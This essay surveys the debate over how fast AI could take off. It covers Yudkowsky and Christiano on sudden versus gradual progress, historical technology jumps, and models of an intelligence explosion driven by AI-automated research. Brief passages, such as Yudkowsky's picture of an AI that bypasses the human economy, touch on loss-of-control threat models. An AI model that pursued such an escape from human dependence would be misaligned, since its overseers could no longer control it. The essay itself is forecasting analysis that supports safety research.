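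Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors work nearly as well. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but this gave the world no useful warning.

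The reactor shows how a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each splitting atom causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to this many in total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. If k is 1, the total grows without limit. The builders raised k slightly with each layer of graphite and uranium, and the layer that took k past 1 was much like the others.

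The physicists, however, predicted roughly which layer would be enough by counting neutrons as the pile grew. People can predict a threshold if they know what to measure, but nobody has an equivalent of the neutron count for AI. Even OpenAI's loss figures don't fill that role, since nobody foresaw which abilities would accompany them, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that thezvi quotes.

Yudkowsky claims that an AI system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that a system with 95% of the ability need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless because somebody still has to sit behind the wheel.

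### Inventions and industries

Christiano's best reply concerns what happened after the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds. Engineers had to improve the aeroplane enormously before it mattered to anyone else. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a conversation from the following week, he argued that inventions start small, with few people working on them, and that jumps are common at that stage. As a technology becomes important, it attracts money and people, and its progress becomes steadier. He thought this had already happened to deep learning.

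He also asked for any example, besides nuclear weapons, of a technology with the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. Even the bomb seemed less sudden to him. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He estimated that the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

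Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer was as good an example for his argument as the bomb, because he had in mind a single invention that could bypass the economy entirely. He thought world output was a poor place to look for jumps, since it depends on so many products and bottlenecks that no one invention changes it much. He expected growth to look ordinary until an AI no longer needed the human economy. That makes his position hard to test beforehand, and Christiano complained that he couldn't get any short-term predictions from it.

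Christiano's rule also has a weakness, because it depends on how broadly one defines a field. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If a small group found a much better route to AI, someone could say afterwards that its method had been a field with few researchers, where jumps are to be expected. The rule is more reliable for a broad field, where many narrow jumps average out, than for any single method.

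### Go programs and chimpanzees

Both men could cite Go as evidence. Before DeepMind took up the game, the best programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's strongest program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five at the earlier rate. After adjusting for extra computing power and for the rating inflation caused by matches between versions of one program, he finally guessed that DeepMind had got about ten years ahead of the trend.

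Christiano argued that AlphaGo made such a big jump because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before, whereas chess programs had received far more work and improved much more steadily. Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go. The two accounts are compatible, since DeepMind took methods that a busy field had already developed and applied them to a neglected problem. Whether AI as a whole could jump in the same way depends on whether important parts of it are still as neglected as Go was.

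Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to people, but only people built reactors. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could make their descendants far better at both. The summary compares this to a company that designs good products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions. AI companies want useful abilities from the start, so they would have made such an obvious change much earlier.

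Yudkowsky answered that a small change to an ape's brain had produced an ability that works in an enormous range of fields. He is right that such changes exist and that an AI researcher might come across one, but a single case from evolution gives little idea of how often people find such a change when they look for it.

### Counting jumps in other technologies

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a count of jumps in the history of technology. Katja Grace and her colleagues collected records for 37 trends, including the size of ships, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives by weight. They extended each trend from its earlier record and converted every sudden advance into years:

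size of jump = (new value − value expected from the trend) ÷ yearly progress on the old trend

Ten events were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. They included the steamship Great Eastern and the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, the atomic bomb in 1945 and a new superconductor in 1987. The group also listed more than 50 jumps that were smaller or less certain.

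AlexNet shows how the method works and how much its result can depend on the years used to calculate the trend. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell 2.4 points in a year, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reached 15.3% in 2012, a further drop of 10.5 points. At the earlier rate that would have taken 4.4 years, so AlexNet was a little over three years ahead. But the best hand-designed features of 2012 scored 26.2%. Measured from 2010 to 2012, the old approach was improving by only one point a year, which would put AlexNet about 11 years ahead.

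The sampling is a bigger problem for forecasters, because Grace and her colleagues sought out trends in which somebody suspected a jump. Ten in 37 therefore overstates how common jumps are. Some of the jumps also depend on an unusual choice of measure. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump in how fast people could cross that ocean but not in how fast aeroplanes flew. Others happened because people decided to spend heavily. The Great Eastern was far larger than any earlier ship because its backers paid for the size, and it failed commercially as a passenger liner. Christiano could fairly say that a jump in size is different from a jump in something that customers wanted.

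A forecaster reviewed the histories of 50 technologies, without selecting them for suspected jumps, and judged that 12 (24%) had probably or possibly seen a big jump. His judgements were quick, and critics disputed several of them. For instance, he counted a new kind of transistor, although the cost of computing fell at about the same rate before and after its invention.

Both counts also cover whole histories, whereas AI forecasters want to know about a particular period. If a technology has a 24% chance of a big jump in a given century, and every decade is equally likely to contain it, the chance for any one decade is less than 3%. Christiano would expect an even lower chance for a technology that is already an industry. Yudkowsky would object that the comparison ignores what is special about AI, which is that it might soon do the inventing itself.

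### A method that needs little further work

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, restated the case for a jump. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects a different learning algorithm to get there, and quickly. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The brain's whole design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and with that one design people invented farming, computers and rockets.

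Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would have enough computing power to train such a system, about a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. Once the new method had done anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, all within two years. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*.

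The figure is so low because he thinks the hard part comes earlier. Language models quickly become competent by imitating human text, but it is then hard to get them beyond what people know. A system that learned everything for itself, as AlphaZero did in its games, would find it hard to reach human level but could then keep improving with little extra work. Weaker versions would therefore come first, as Christiano expects, but hardly anyone would notice them because language models could already do more, so the result would look like a jump to most people.

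Byrnes concedes that highly profitable breakthroughs seldom arrive years after they became possible, though he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody has proved despite a $1 million prize. The comparison is imperfect because a learning algorithm that is half right, unlike half a proof, usually produces results that researchers can measure. If he is right that a gaming card has enough computing power, a very small group could make the discovery, but thousands of people have also already had the means to make it and have failed.

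Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, replied with probabilities. He gave about 3% to an extreme version, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. He gave about 10% to a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress happening before AI systems can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to such a jump at any time before vastly superhuman AI. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility.

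Greenblatt's rough conversion equates two years of progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which combines the number of operations with how well the methods use them. That is close to the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute, so Greenblatt's jump would be something like discovering the transformer six years late, when 2023 computers were already available to run it. Researchers actually found it early, and the gain grew gradually as they used more compute.

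Greenblatt also takes the years since 2021 as evidence. Christiano's view, unlike Yudkowsky's, predicted massive investment in AI well before superintelligence. That investment came, and Greenblatt thinks it should roughly double the odds of the gradual view against the sudden one. Someone who had put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 50% would lower it to 33%, and someone who started at 90% would lower it to 82%. All of these numbers are one informed person's guesses, and he expected some to change with further thought.

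### How much would a successor share with language models?

Astral Codex Ten addresses the same dispute by placing AI methods on a family tree. Today's chatbots share a very recent common ancestor. The kind of successor LeCun expects would also use deep learning, but not the transformer. Almost any successor would use neural networks, because the brain is one. A successor with a more recent ancestor in common with today's chatbots could use more of the existing chips, software and know-how from the start.

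The blog's guess is that this would let growth resume at the old rate, without a jump. The reason it gives is that new methods in the past proved useful by letting scaling continue after an older method could no longer turn more compute into better results.

That guess is in some tension with another of the blog's claims, that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing alternatives while language models keep improving. If so, a better method could go unused while the stock of computers grows. The first laboratory to try it could then immediately train it at full size. If the method's advantage grew with compute, its results would be well above the trend. Christiano thinks this kind of neglect is what makes jumps possible. But the neglect is probably far from complete, since Sutskever and LeCun both left large companies to look for alternatives with a great deal of investors' money.

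Astral Codex Ten also considers whether the next big idea will be harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easiest ones first. It answers that fields gain researchers, which has tended to keep the time between advances about constant, and that AI systems will soon join them. A forecaster who relies on this argument needs to know how much progress extra research effort produces.

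### When AI systems do the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software makes the systems better researchers, which speeds up progress, but the easiest improvements run out, which slows it down. A short formula shows which effect wins:

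S = E^r

S is the efficiency of AI software, and E is the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The power r is the number of times S doubles each time E doubles.

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the researchers here are AI systems running on that software, so after each doubling they also get through twice as much work in a month. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last one. Suppose the first takes six months:

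| r | Months for each of the first four doublings | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | speeds up |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | stays the same |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | slows down |

Research by AI systems would accelerate only if r is above 1. In past data, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between doubling times of eight months for training a model and about four months for running one. If research effort doubles every year, r is 2. They conclude that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, so research by AI systems would accelerate.

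They measure effort by the number of human researchers, but AI research also needs computers for experiments. If the computing power available for experiments is the right measure of effort, and it has doubled every six months, the same history gives an r of 1. Any faster growth in computing power puts r below 1. The choice of measure therefore determines which row of the table applies. The six-month figure may also be too optimistic for a fixed stock of computers, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain in training efficiency depended on growing budgets.

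Eth and Davidson discuss two such obstacles. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI can take months to train. They think better algorithms could ease both by reducing the computation that experiments and training runs need. A successor to language models could also have quite different returns to research effort (r). They cite a survey of computer algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of algorithm families had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every year or faster.

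In the top row of the table, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of them would fit into less than 21 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth of this kind is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because the time AI systems take to build their successors must shrink rapidly towards zero. By the seventh doubling in that row, they would have to do this, including training, in less than a month. Ord adds that growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, for instance if every generation took a month but brought a bigger improvement than the one before.

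A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a case with much slower growth. If designing better machines has the same diminishing returns as searching further ahead in chess, the rate of improvement might depend only on the logarithm of intelligence. Raising a machine's intelligence from 1,000 units to a million would then only double its rate of progress, and its intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line. The author finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible for machine design but doesn't claim to know.

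### An avalanche in 2027 or a weak loop

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects something between a single big idea and a runaway loop. In his article for OpenAI, he suggests that many fundamental advances in pre-training could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He draws on the example of mathematics, where OpenAI suddenly got results after posing open problems to its models for more than a year. He thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly, though he grants that it relies more on experiments.

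The main difference between the two fields is the need for experiments, since a computer can check a formal proof without training anything. This difference may not be decisive. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a little over a day. A laboratory with 100,000 such chips could repeat that amount of experimentation tens of thousands of times a day. Small experiments would not reveal ideas that help only in large runs, but researchers could still use them to find many others.

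The effect of an avalanche of ideas depends on how much their gains overlap. Twenty advances that each made training 1.3 times as efficient would together make it about 190 times as efficient if their gains were independent. If the gains overlapped as much as those from the four later changes to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested together, training would become about three times as efficient, which is no more than an ordinary year of algorithmic progress by Ord's figure.

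Naam doubts that improvements would feed on themselves without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor, in that the loop sustains itself only if each 10% improvement in AI leads to at least another 10%. On the simplest reading of his figure, the present loop returns only 1% or 2%. All the later rounds together would then add a useful but small 1 to 2.5 percentage points to the original 10%.

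In Eth and Davidson's formula, a loop that weak would mean an r of 0.1 to 0.2 if AI systems did all the research. That is hard to reconcile with their account of past progress, in which software efficiency doubled every six months. With an r of 0.2, research effort would have had to grow about a thousandfold every year to produce that rate. Part of Naam's shortfall therefore probably comes from research that AI systems can't yet do alone, and that part could shrink quickly.

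His evidence on this point comes from inside the laboratories. Without human help, OpenAI's models finished only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Based on Epoch's capability index, GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks of about four hours on METR's tests, 16 times as long. Anthropic reported that its models led or collaborated on more than 90% of research tasks, but recorded none that they completed autonomously.

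Naam points out that the tasks at OpenAI differ from METR's, so the factor of 16 doesn't measure a single gap. The flat success rate from January to July is a bigger problem for predictions of a rapid takeoff, but researchers may assign harder work as the models improve. That would keep the success rate level even as the models became more useful. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

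Naam's and Pachocki's forecasts could both come true. An avalanche requires only that AI systems find many ideas people have missed, and it could end when those ideas run out. A self-sustaining loop also needs each round of discoveries to make the next one at least as large. If Pachocki is right about the ideas and Naam about the loop, pre-training would improve unusually fast for a year or two and then slow down again. At first, OpenAI's loss curve would look much the same whether or not the loop was self-sustaining.
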